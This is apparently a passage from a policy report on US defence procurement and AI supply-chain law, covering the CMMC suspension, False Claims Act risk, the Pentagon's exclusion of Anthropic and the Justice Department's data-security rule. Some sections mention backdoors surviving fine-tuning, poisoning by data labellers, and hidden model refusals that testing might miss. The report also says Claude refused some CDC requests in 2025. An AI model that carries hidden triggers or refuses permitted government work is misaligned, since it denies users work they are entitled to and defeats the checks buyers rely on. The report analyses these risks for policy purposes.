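The second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have introduced assessments by private firms for many contracts, but the department suspended it on 13 July. In its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), the department blamed "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens", which it said were pushing innovative companies out of defence work. It also stopped the two later phases, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*.

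Contracting officers may now ask only for self-assessments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), they must remove requirements for outside assessments from open solicitations as soon as practicable, and from existing contracts at the next option or routine modification.

Assessors were in short supply. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* counts 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. Secureframe reports that 1,074 companies had Level 2 certificates by March 2026, in an industry of 200,000 to 300,000 organisations. Most of those organisations would never have needed a certificate, so the ratio exaggerates the backlog, but the second phase was only eight months away. GAO, Congress's auditor, had found that the department had not planned for the possibility that private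 assessors couldn't meet demand.

The argument from cost is less convincing. The Small Business Administration put compliance at up to about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) gives the companion figure of about $388,600 for a firm that may assess itself. The difference is $205,200, or roughly a third of the larger figure. This comparison is only a rough guide, since the two figures may describe different kinds of firm, but it suggests that most of the expense comes from meeting and documenting the security requirements, which the suspension leaves in place.

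Responses to the department's request for comments support this. *CMMC Pause*, a summary by the security company Hive Systems of Federal News Network's reporting, says internal Pentagon summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information needed protection, and some objected to the price of outside assessments. Clearer labelling of CUI would probably save small firms more than a pause would, since a firm that can't tell which files are sensitive has to protect all of them.

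The department gave a task force 60 days to review the scheme, which ran to 11 September. The chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, promised to publish its report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). After the comment period closed on 14 August, Davies said that the department had received more than 1,100 responses, according to DefenseScoop. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems lists among them:

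- better marking of CUI and more consistent guidance for assessors
- credit for work done under other security frameworks
- different deadlines for fixing some gaps
- a move to the newer third revision of SP 800-171
- a narrower restart of the second phase

These were options, and the department doesn't appear to have announced a decision by early December, so CMMC remains in its first phase.

A contractor may still need an outside certificate to win work from another company. The suspension limits what Pentagon officials can demand, but large "prime" contractors can still set terms for their suppliers. According to Secureframe, L3Harris Missile Solutions sent a notice telling suppliers that handle CUI to prove their certification by 30 July 2026. Lockheed Martin lets suppliers that have attested to Level 2 skip a risk questionnaire. If the assistant's contractor sells through a company like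 these, that company's rules could be stricter than the government's.

### When a false security statement becomes fraud

With outside assessments suspended, much of the enforcement depends on the False Claims Act, a Civil War statute. It penalises anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money, or a false statement that matters to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who signs a statement without checking it can be liable. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

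Applied to security, the argument is that a contractor makes a false claim if it says it has the protections its contract requires when it doesn't, or sends invoices while knowing it lacks them. The missing protections must be important enough to affect the government's decision to pay. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* cites settlements of $4.6 million by MORSE Corp and $875,000 by Georgia Tech Research Corporation, and stresses that liability came from the false statement and did not depend on a breach.

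Under the Pentagon's scoring method, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it hasn't met, so its score can fall as low as −203. A June 2026 case involved LOGZONE, an Alabama company with two Navy contracts, which government assessors had scored at −170. The company agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had knowingly billed the Navy while failing to meet the contracts' security requirements, according to Secureframe.

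*DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) argues that the suspension may make such cases more likely. A private assessor would have caught some errors before a company made a formal claim to the government. Now no outside assessor checks the company's own score and yearly affirmation, so an optimistic employee can create a liability that lasts for years. Reed Smith's *CMMC slows down* advises contractors to keep documents supporting their scores, including plans for closing any gaps.

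Fear of a lawsuit helps deter violations, but it is a poor substitute for inspection. The alleged failures at LOGZONE began in May 2021 and lasted almost four years, and the settlement came more than a year after they ended. That would have given attackers plenty of time to take the Navy's data. The law also depends on someone noticing the failure, usually an insider or a government assessor, and it does nothing about a company that honestly but wrongly believes it complies.

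For AI, the larger limit is that the False Claims Act enforces only what the government has asked for. If a contract doesn't mention training data, a contractor that never examined its data has made no false statement about it. This is another reason the end of the general attestation requirement matters, since suppliers can't be held liable for false attestations that agencies no longer request.

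### What the assistant's contractor must do today

The table compares the contractor's position at the benefits office with its position if it sells the same assistant to a defence office that handles CUI. It assumes that the assistant isn't part of a national security system.

| Subject | Benefits office | Defence office |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting information | Meet the 15 basic requirements in FAR 52.240-93, and any stricter terms in the contract | Meet those and the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, second revision |
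| Proving it | Answer whatever the agency asks | Assess itself every three years, record the score, affirm compliance yearly, and accept a government assessment if chosen |
| Reporting incidents | Follow the contract | Report within 72 hours under DFARS 252.204-7012 |
| Using agency data for training | Get explicit consent first, under the terms that M-25-22 requires | The same |
| Changing the AI | Give notice as the contract requires | The same |
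| Software attestation or SBOM | Supply one if the agency asks | The same |
| Origin of the model and its data | No general duty | No general duty until the Pentagon carries out section 1513, though bans on certain suppliers apply |
| Statements about security | Make sure they are true | The same |

Companies may see the same clause under two different numbers. In February 2026, a rewrite of the purchasing rules renumbered FAR 52.204-21 as 52.240-93 but kept its 15 requirements. DFARS 252.204-7020, which covers government assessments, became 252.240-7997. Older contracts and some of the Pentagon's pages still use the old numbers.

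The defence contractor must also pass the protections down to any subcontractor that handles covered information. A cloud company that stores such information must meet security requirements equivalent to the government's "moderate" baseline for cloud services. The labelling firm that supplied the fine-tuning examples might have no duties if it never saw a defence document, even though it is in a good position to poison the model.

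Nothing in the table requires the contractor to compare its copy of the base model with the published hash. The contractor would still be wise to do so, and to keep a dated record of the model version, the fine-tuning data, the people who wrote and checked that data, and the libraries in each release. This work takes little effort while the contractor is building the system and is sometimes impossible afterwards. If the Pentagon writes the rules that section 1513 calls for, it will probably want these records.

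The contractor should also avoid claiming in a sales proposal that the model is free of backdoors, because it has no way of knowing this and the government can sue for three times its losses. It can truthfully say that it checked the hash, scanned the files for malicious code and tested the assistant on a stated set of cases.

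## When can the government shut out an AI supplier?

An agency can decline to buy from almost any company and can usually end a contract. Under three legal powers, officials can also keep a supplier out of other companies' contracts or forbid private deals with it. Congress has also banned certain Chinese AI from defence and intelligence work. In 2026 the Department of Defense used two of the three powers against an American developer, Anthropic, after a dispute over how the military could use its model, Claude. A court in California set one of those exclusions aside, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

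### The three exclusion powers

The defence statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a company from contracts for national security systems. The ruling in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) sets out what the Secretary must do first:

1. Consult procurement officials and, under the department's own regulations, obtain a joint recommendation based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.
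2. Put two findings in writing: that national security requires the exclusion as a way to lower supply-chain risk, and that no milder measure is reasonably available.
3. Notify committees of Congress, explaining which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they wouldn't work.

The statute defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it.

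The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives a similar power to the head of any executive agency. The agency head must make the same two written findings, but the definition of risk is wider. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, as quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). FASCSA also allows orders that cover many agencies at once, on the recommendation of an interagency council. The Director of National Intelligence issued the first such order in 2025, against the Swiss software company Acronis.

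The Commerce Department's power comes from Executive Order 13873 of 2019, which relies on the same emergency-powers statute as the cloud provisions of the 2023 AI order. Unlike the other two powers, it covers sales between private companies, but it applies only to technology from suppliers that a foreign adversary owns, controls, directs or has jurisdiction over. In 2024 Commerce used it to stop the Russian firm Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States.

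| | Defence statute | FASCSA | Commerce's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can block | Contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | An agency's contracts and subcontracts for information technology | Purchases, imports and use anywhere in the US |
| Finding required | Exclusion is necessary, and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same, under a wider definition of risk | A link to a foreign adversary, and an undue or unacceptable risk |
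| Notice to the supplier | None required in advance by the statute | Before the decision, with a chance to respond, unless the need is urgent | An initial decision, then 30 days to respond |
| Route to court | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | Usually a federal district court |

### Bans on foreign AI and chips

Section 1532 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 spares the Pentagon from making a separate finding about each Chinese supplier. The department must remove "covered AI" from its systems and devices, and its contractors can't use such AI either, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* explains that the term takes in AI developed by:

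- DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer, or any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports
- a company based in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or under unmitigated ownership, control or influence from one of them
- a company on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List, or on the government's list of Chinese military companies

The screening list includes companies from many countries, so the ban extends beyond the four named. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers case by case for purposes such as research, evaluation and counterintelligence. Freshfields expects that contractors will have to certify their compliance, which would expose them to liability under the False Claims Act if they were wrong.

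Under section 6604, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the intelligence agencies must write guidelines that require removing DeepSeek from national security systems. In WilmerHale's summary, this is narrower than the Pentagon's ban because it names one developer. Neither section covers a civilian benefits office.

A supplier that Congress names in a statute gets no notice or hearing. Kaspersky argued that an earlier ban of this kind was an unconstitutional punishment, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2018.

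Section 5949 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2023 sets a separate ban for hardware. From 23 December 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronic products or services containing chips from three Chinese manufacturers: SMIC, which makes processors for other companies, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Officials can add other companies with ties to the governments of the four countries. Agencies don't have to remove equipment they already own.

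The main AI accelerators in American data centres don't come from these three companies. But a server also contains memory, storage and dozens of minor controllers, and a cloud company may not know who made each one. The assistant's contractor would have to rely on what the cloud company told it, and the cloud company would have to rely on the server maker's records.

### Does a ban reach a US product built on Chinese weights?

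An American company could download open weights from DeepSeek, fine-tune them and run the result on its own servers in the United States. Perplexity, an American search company, did much the same in 2025 when it released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model retrained to remove Chinese censorship. Could a defence contractor use such a product?

The definition of covered AI depends on who developed it, so the servers' location doesn't settle whether a model is covered. Running a Chinese model in Virginia protects confidentiality by keeping users' questions away from China, but it doesn't remove a backdoor planted before the download. Experiments have shown that some backdoors survive fine-tuning.

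The argument for applying the ban to an American company's fine-tuned version of a DeepSeek model is that nearly everything the product can do comes from DeepSeek's training. A ban that ended with a few hours of fine-tuning would be easy to evade. Section 1532 also covers "successor" AI, but Freshfields describes this as AI developed by DeepSeek and High Flyer affiliates and says it raises complex questions about how far the ban extends. If "successor" means only DeepSeek's own later models, it doesn't cover the American company's version.

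An American company that modifies a DeepSeek model can argue that it developed the product it sells. DeepSeek's own releases give this argument some weight. DeepSeek has published versions of Meta's Llama that it trained further, and most people would call those DeepSeek's AI despite their American base. If the last company to train a model is its developer, then Perplexity developed R1 1776, its version of DeepSeek's R1. To count both the Llama versions and R1 1776 as "developed by" DeepSeek, the term has to include everyone who contributed substantially to the weights.

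That broader reading is probably the better one for a security law, and a contractor would be unwise to risk a contract on the narrower one. The broader reading would also cover open weights from other companies based in China, such as Alibaba. A model that an American company trained from scratch on a Chinese model's answers would be a harder case, because it would contain none of the Chinese model's weights.

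Whether a civilian agency can shut out an AI supplier depends on its contract or on an order under one of the general powers. Commerce's power covers technology that someone under Chinese jurisdiction "designed" or "developed", so it could apply to the fine-tuned product. But the emergency-powers statute exempts "informational materials", and two courts relied on that exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. A developer that gives away its weights might argue that they are informational materials too.

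### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

The supply-chain risk label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The Pentagon did not accuse Anthropic of such ties. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, which the department had granted after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million.

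The department used a version of Claude made for national security work. Its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the Northern District of California, the policy was purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically and couldn't see how the department used the model.

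In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that no supplier should hold a veto over the military, and in January 2026 he ordered that all of the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language.

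An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

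The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March under both the defence statute and FASCSA, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic challenged the two designations separately on 9 March because FASCSA cases can go only to the D.C. Circuit.

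### The government's argument

The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the risk had grown in stages, as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, then sought "an approval role in the operational decision chain", then took the dispute to the press, and finally questioned the use of Claude during active operations. He wrote that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

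The government later focused less on whether Anthropic could switch Claude off and more on the risk from future versions. A developer decides through training what a model will and won't do, and nobody can find those decisions by inspecting the weights. The military will eventually need a newer version, which it can't fully trust if it can't trust the developer. Testing may not reveal a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances.

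Some evidence also suggested that Claude's built-in limits could interfere with government work. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem.

Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier creates uncertainty for the people who depend on a critical system if it reserves control over the system's lawful military uses. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government.

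### The California ruling on the defence statute

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The ruling concerned the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, Trump's order to agencies, and Hegseth's order to contractors.

Lin held that the statute covers covert acts and hacks by an adversary, and that openly insisting on a contract term is neither. The government had offered no reason to think that Anthropic would go from refusing a term to sabotaging its own product. It also did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The department and cloud providers test each new version before it is used. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

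The department had also skipped steps. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, such as simply ending the contracts. The risk assessment came from Michael, but the department's regulations required one from the under secretary for intelligence.

Lin concluded that the security rationale was a pretext and that the government was unlawfully punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's memorandum came one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, two days after writing that Anthropic posed an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By April, the government was also discussing work with Anthropic's new Mythos model.

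The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Lin set aside that ban and the designation, but left the department free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts lawfully. A week after the ruling, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the Pentagon was standing by the blacklist and that the administration did not fully agree about Anthropic.

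### The appeals ruling on FASCSA

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

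Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on FASCSA's wider definition, which covers "any person" and not only adversaries. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good or bad reasons. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that can deny the department a function it wants. The definition therefore "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

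Anthropic's lack of a remote switch didn't change the result, because the department would need new versions and Anthropic would shape each of them. The majority also accepted that checking every contractor's use of Claude would be slow and uncertain, so Hegseth could end its use entirely. It held that any error in giving notice was harmless, because Anthropic had received the department's reasons on 19 March and responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his decision.

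The D.C. Circuit rejected the free-speech claim. It found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused to accept an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and courts often interpret a general word in a list by the words around it. Henderson concluded that "manipulate" covers deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception, and found support in the law's history. On that reading, a company that states its restrictions in a contract and enforces them openly isn't manipulating anything.

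Henderson also argued that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Under the majority's definition, as CCIA quotes the dissent, a contractor willing and able to enforce such restrictions poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

| Question | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
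|---|---|---|
| Which statute? | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | FASCSA |
| Whose acts create the risk? | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Can openly enforced restrictions qualify? | No | Yes |
| Could notice come after the decision? | No, because the government showed no urgency | Yes, because the department needed to act quickly |
| Why did the department act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
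| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The two courts could disagree about supply-chain risk without contradicting each other because the statutes define it differently. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, since Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process don't depend on which statute the Pentagon cites.

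### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full D.C. Circuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. It also argues that a single sentence claiming urgency couldn't justify skipping advance notice, that the exclusion violated due process, and that the majority ignored the department's hostile statements about Anthropic's views.

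The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases the prediction on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive. The court appears not to have decided by 6 December, so the FASCSA exclusion remains in force.

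The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The exclusion doesn't stop a contractor from using Claude for unrelated customers, and it doesn't apply to a civilian benefits office.

### What NSPM-11 adds

Trump issued NSPM-11 in June 2026, after the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic but before either court had given its main ruling. Section 2(c) makes part of the Pentagon's position a policy for all national security agencies. They must not let any company block the use of a system they depend on, disable it or secretly alter it.

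Much of this is ordinary good practice. An agency can require the developer to deliver a copy that runs on government-controlled machines, keep the old version available, and let the agency test each new version before it goes live. According to the California ruling, Claude's deployment at the Pentagon already worked largely this way. An assistant that runs on the developer's servers and that the agency uses over the internet would be much further from meeting the policy.

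It is less clear whether section 2(c) rules out usage terms. A contract term that forbids a use doesn't physically prevent it, and the military could break the contract and argue about damages later. But for an agency that intends to keep its contracts, the term does prevent the use. A refusal trained into the model fits section 2(c) more closely, although the agency can find many of these refusals by testing a version before accepting it.

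Section 3(b) requires the government to end the contracts of companies that repeatedly act against such policies, which is a milder measure than a designation. The government can normally end a contract for its own convenience if it pays for the work already done, and the company can take a dispute about payment to a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims. The company loses that customer, but other contractors don't have to remove its product. Section 3(b) also applies only after repeated conduct, whereas the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over a single negotiation.

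### Should usage terms count as a supply-chain risk?

To a commander, it makes little difference whether a system fails because of a saboteur or a principled developer. Availability is part of security, and a supplier's terms can affect it. The problem is worse further down the supply chain. If a contractor builds Claude into a logistics program, the Pentagon may depend on software with restrictions that it never negotiated and may not know about. Ending its own contract with Anthropic wouldn't remove them. This is the best argument for the majority's result, though Lin noted that Michael never raised the subcontractor problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary purchasing rules have ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

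But a buyer can read a contractual restriction before signing, then plan around it or choose another supplier. The exclusion statutes let officials act quickly and with little notice because buyers can't protect themselves this way against secret sabotage. Those shortcuts make less sense when the supposed danger is a restriction stated in the supplier's terms of service.

The majority's definition also has no obvious limit when applied to AI. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and so "manipulates" its product in the majority's sense. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is also true of the technology Anthropic's competitors make. The remaining limits on exclusion are the findings that it is necessary and that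 no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and the majority applied them with considerable deference.

A broad definition may make the supply chain less safe. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. They may also become more hesitant to report problems. A developer is less likely to give the Pentagon valuable security information, such as a warning that its model is unreliable for a particular use, if the warning could count as evidence of hostility.

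The government would do better to reserve the designation for hidden or hostile interference and for suppliers that can change or disable a deployed system without the buyer's consent. Agencies could handle usage terms through contracts, by requiring prime contractors to disclose the restrictions on every model in their products and by refusing products whose restrictions don't suit the mission. Under this approach, the Pentagon could still have replaced Claude, and would only have had to explain why another product met its needs better.

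## Which rules protect the data that AI systems are built on and handle?

The main binding federal rule protecting this data is the Justice Department's Data Security Program, which restricts deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to Americans' sensitive personal data. The program governs who can access the data but doesn't require anyone to check it for tampering. US agencies have published non-binding advice on tampering. Contract terms limit what federal suppliers may do with the government's own data.

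### Three kinds of data

An AI system depends on the training data that shaped its weights, the inputs that customers type or upload, and the data it can reach while it works, such as files, databases and mailboxes. For the benefits office's assistant, the training data is the text used to train the base model and the contractor's fine-tuning examples. The inputs are the caseworkers' questions, and the assistant can reach the case files.

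Poisoned training data can affect every customer of a model, and removing its effects may require retraining the model. An input normally affects one conversation, but a supplier that keeps it can train on it later. The data a system can reach is often the largest exposure, because an intruder who controls the system may be able to read every file it can open. Federal rules mostly depend on whose data it is and who gets access to it, rather than on whether it is training data, an input, or data the system can reach.

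### The emergency powers behind the Data Security Program

President Biden ordered the programme in February 2024 through Executive Order 14117, which relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once a president has declared an emergency over an unusual foreign threat, the Act lets them restrict dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Biden expanded the emergency that President Trump had declared in 2019 over foreign technology. That emergency also supports the Commerce Department's power to ban suppliers. The Trump administration kept the programme, and the Department of Justice's *Data Security* page describes it as "what are effectively export controls".

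The detailed terms are in the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), a final rule that took effect on 8 April 2025 as part 202 of title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule generally does not cover data deals between Americans, because the emergency power requires a foreign interest. The department interprets the statute's exemption for "informational materials" as covering expressive works such as publications, photographs and news feeds, so an American publisher could sell a Chinese AI developer its existing archive of articles as training data. The department excludes technical and functional data from the exemption, but the TikTok rulings suggest that a court might disagree.

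A president could also end the programme without Congress. That seems unlikely soon, since administrations of both parties have supported it.

### Which people and data does it cover?

The rule names six "countries of concern": Russia, China, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. Hong Kong and Macau count as part of China. Dealings with "covered persons" also fall under the rule. These include:

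- foreign companies that have their headquarters in one of those countries or were set up under its laws
- foreign companies in which those countries or other covered persons own at least 50%
- foreign individuals who live mainly in one of those countries, or who work for its government or for a covered company
- anyone else the Attorney General designates

Citizenship alone doesn't make someone a covered person. A Chinese citizen living in Ohio counts as a US person, and one living in France is covered only if their employer makes them so or the government designates them.

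Most of the restrictions apply only to "bulk" data. The thresholds are lower for data that could do more harm.

| Type of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face or voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
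| Personal health data | 10,000 people |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

When a dataset combines several types of data, the lowest threshold applies. Health records on 5,000 people would ordinarily fall below the threshold, but adding precise locations from the patients' phones lowers it to 1,000. Two kinds of government-related data have no threshold: precise locations within listed sensitive areas, and personal data that a seller markets as belonging to current or recent government staff.

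The rule still applies to data after a company encrypts it or removes names from it. But it excludes data that is lawfully available to everyone in open repositories, including much of the web text that developers train on. Information that a company derives from public material can still be covered. In one of the department's examples, a company scrapes public photos from social media, computes face prints from them to train a facial-recognition system, and hires a project manager who lives in a country of concern. The face prints are covered data even though the photos were public.

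The thresholds count what one American person or company makes available to one foreign party over 12 months. A hospital that paid a Chinese company for a chatbot and gave it the records of 12,000 patients would exceed the limit. If 12,000 people each typed their own medical history into the same chatbot, the company could end up with much the same information, but each person would be far below the limit. The Department of Justice has left open the possibility of further rules on scraping and on services linked to hostile states.

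### Prohibited and restricted deals

The rule prohibits Americans from knowingly selling or licensing covered data to a covered person, a practice it calls data brokerage. It also prohibits deals that give a covered person access to bulk genomic or similar biological data. An American company that sells covered data to a buyer in any other foreign country must make the buyer promise not to pass the data on to a covered person through a similar deal.

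A transaction is "restricted" if an American company hires a covered person, buys services from one or accepts a substantial investment from one, and this gives that person access to covered data. The company may go ahead only if it meets CISA's security requirements. "Access" includes the ability to read data, so a supplier with administrator rights over a database has access to all of it, even if the job involves only a few records.

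CISA's *Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* (2025) cover both the company's systems and the data. Among other things, the company must:

- keep an inventory of its equipment and update it at least monthly
- approve new hardware and software before installing it
- use multifactor authentication where feasible, or passwords of at least 15 characters
- fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit in internet-facing systems within 45 days
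- keep access and security logs for at least 12 months

The 45-day limit looks long now that civilian agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. The approval requirement could help against attacks such as the LiteLLM compromise if the company checks each new version, not just the package name.

To protect the data itself, the company chooses a combination of masking, encryption, privacy-preserving computation and access controls. The combination must "fully and effectively" prevent covered persons from accessing data that they could read or link to individuals. The company can't store encryption keys with the data or in a country of concern.

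A company that engages in restricted transactions must also run a written compliance programme, keep records for ten years and have an independent auditor examine those transactions every year. By comparison, most defence contractors may now assess themselves under CMMC. The auditor reports to the company, though, so the Justice Department might not see an audit that finds problems unless it asks.

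### When does selling a model count as selling the data?

A model can memorise parts of its training data, so a customer may be able to recover personal records by asking the right questions. The Department of Justice gives the example of a US subsidiary that trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company in a country of concern. Because the subsidiary knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce patients' data, the sale to its parent is prohibited, even though the licence doesn't mention the data.

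In another example, an online gambling company trains an algorithm on personal identifiers to find impulsive users for targeted advertising. A subsidiary of a company in a country of concern then licenses the algorithm so that its parent can extract the identifiers. The department treats this as illegal evasion.

Training a model on covered data therefore doesn't by itself restrict the model. The restriction depends on whether a covered person could extract the data and whether the seller should have known that. The rule doesn't set an acceptable rate of leakage or prescribe a test. A developer that checks its model for memorised records and fixes what it finds is in a better position than one that avoids checking, since "should have known" can cover wilful ignorance.

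The department limits covered transactions to dealings that involve payment or other valuable consideration, so a developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download and receives nothing in return is probably not engaged in data brokerage, even if the model has memorised the same health records. This makes little sense as security policy, because a foreign intelligence service with its own copy could try to extract records as often as it liked.

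### A worked example: the labelling contract

Suppose a US health-AI company has records on 15,000 American patients and wants a Chinese-owned labelling company to mark signs of disease in them. The health company can work through the rule in four steps.

1. **Is the data covered?** Yes, if the labelling company gets access to all the records, because 15,000 is above the threshold of 10,000 for health data. Removing the names first doesn't change this. Sending records on 8,000 people would keep the company below the threshold, but sending 4,000 more people's records six months later would bring the total to 12,000.
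2. **Is the labelling company a covered person?** If it is a foreign company and its Chinese owner holds at least 50%, yes. If it exists solely under US law, it counts as a US person despite its owner, unless the Attorney General has designated it. It would then have to follow the rule itself before giving its parent or staff in China access.
3. **Is the deal prohibited or restricted?** Paying for labelling is a vendor agreement, so the deal is restricted. It would be prohibited if the records included genomic data on more than 100 people, or if the health company was selling the records for the labelling company's own use.
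4. **Can the company meet the security requirements?** This is the hardest step, because the labelling company's staff have to see what they are labelling. Encryption protects files in transit and storage but can't hide an image from the person marking it.

CISA allows de-identification as a way to meet its requirements, even though de-identified data still counts towards the threshold. The health company must make sure nobody could identify the patients from the material, either alone or combined with other data the labelling company is known to hold. Cropped scans with no names or dates might pass, but full medical histories probably wouldn't, because an unusual combination of illnesses, ages and treatment dates can identify someone. It may be simplest to use another labelling company.

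That solution leaves a gap if the health company hires a third-country firm that isn't a covered person, and that firm gives records to staff living in China. The rule normally doesn't apply to either contract unless the health company arranged the structure to get around the rule or knew that was its purpose. A careful company would therefore ask where the labellers live, although the rule doesn't always require it to.

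### Penalties and enforcement so far

The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $1 million labelling contract, the maximum would be $2 million. Wilful violations are crimes that carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

Bloomberg Government's *Rule Protecting Sensitive Data From Foreign Threats Takes Force* (2025) describes the department's 90-day grace period, ending on 8 July 2025, for companies making good-faith efforts to comply. The audit and compliance-programme duties began on 6 October. Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz (2026), in *Act before the notice arrives*, call enforcement "active" but name no penalty or prosecution by the department. The department may have investigations that it hasn't announced. Companies that reject a prohibited data-brokerage offer must report it within 14 days,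 which should give investigators leads.

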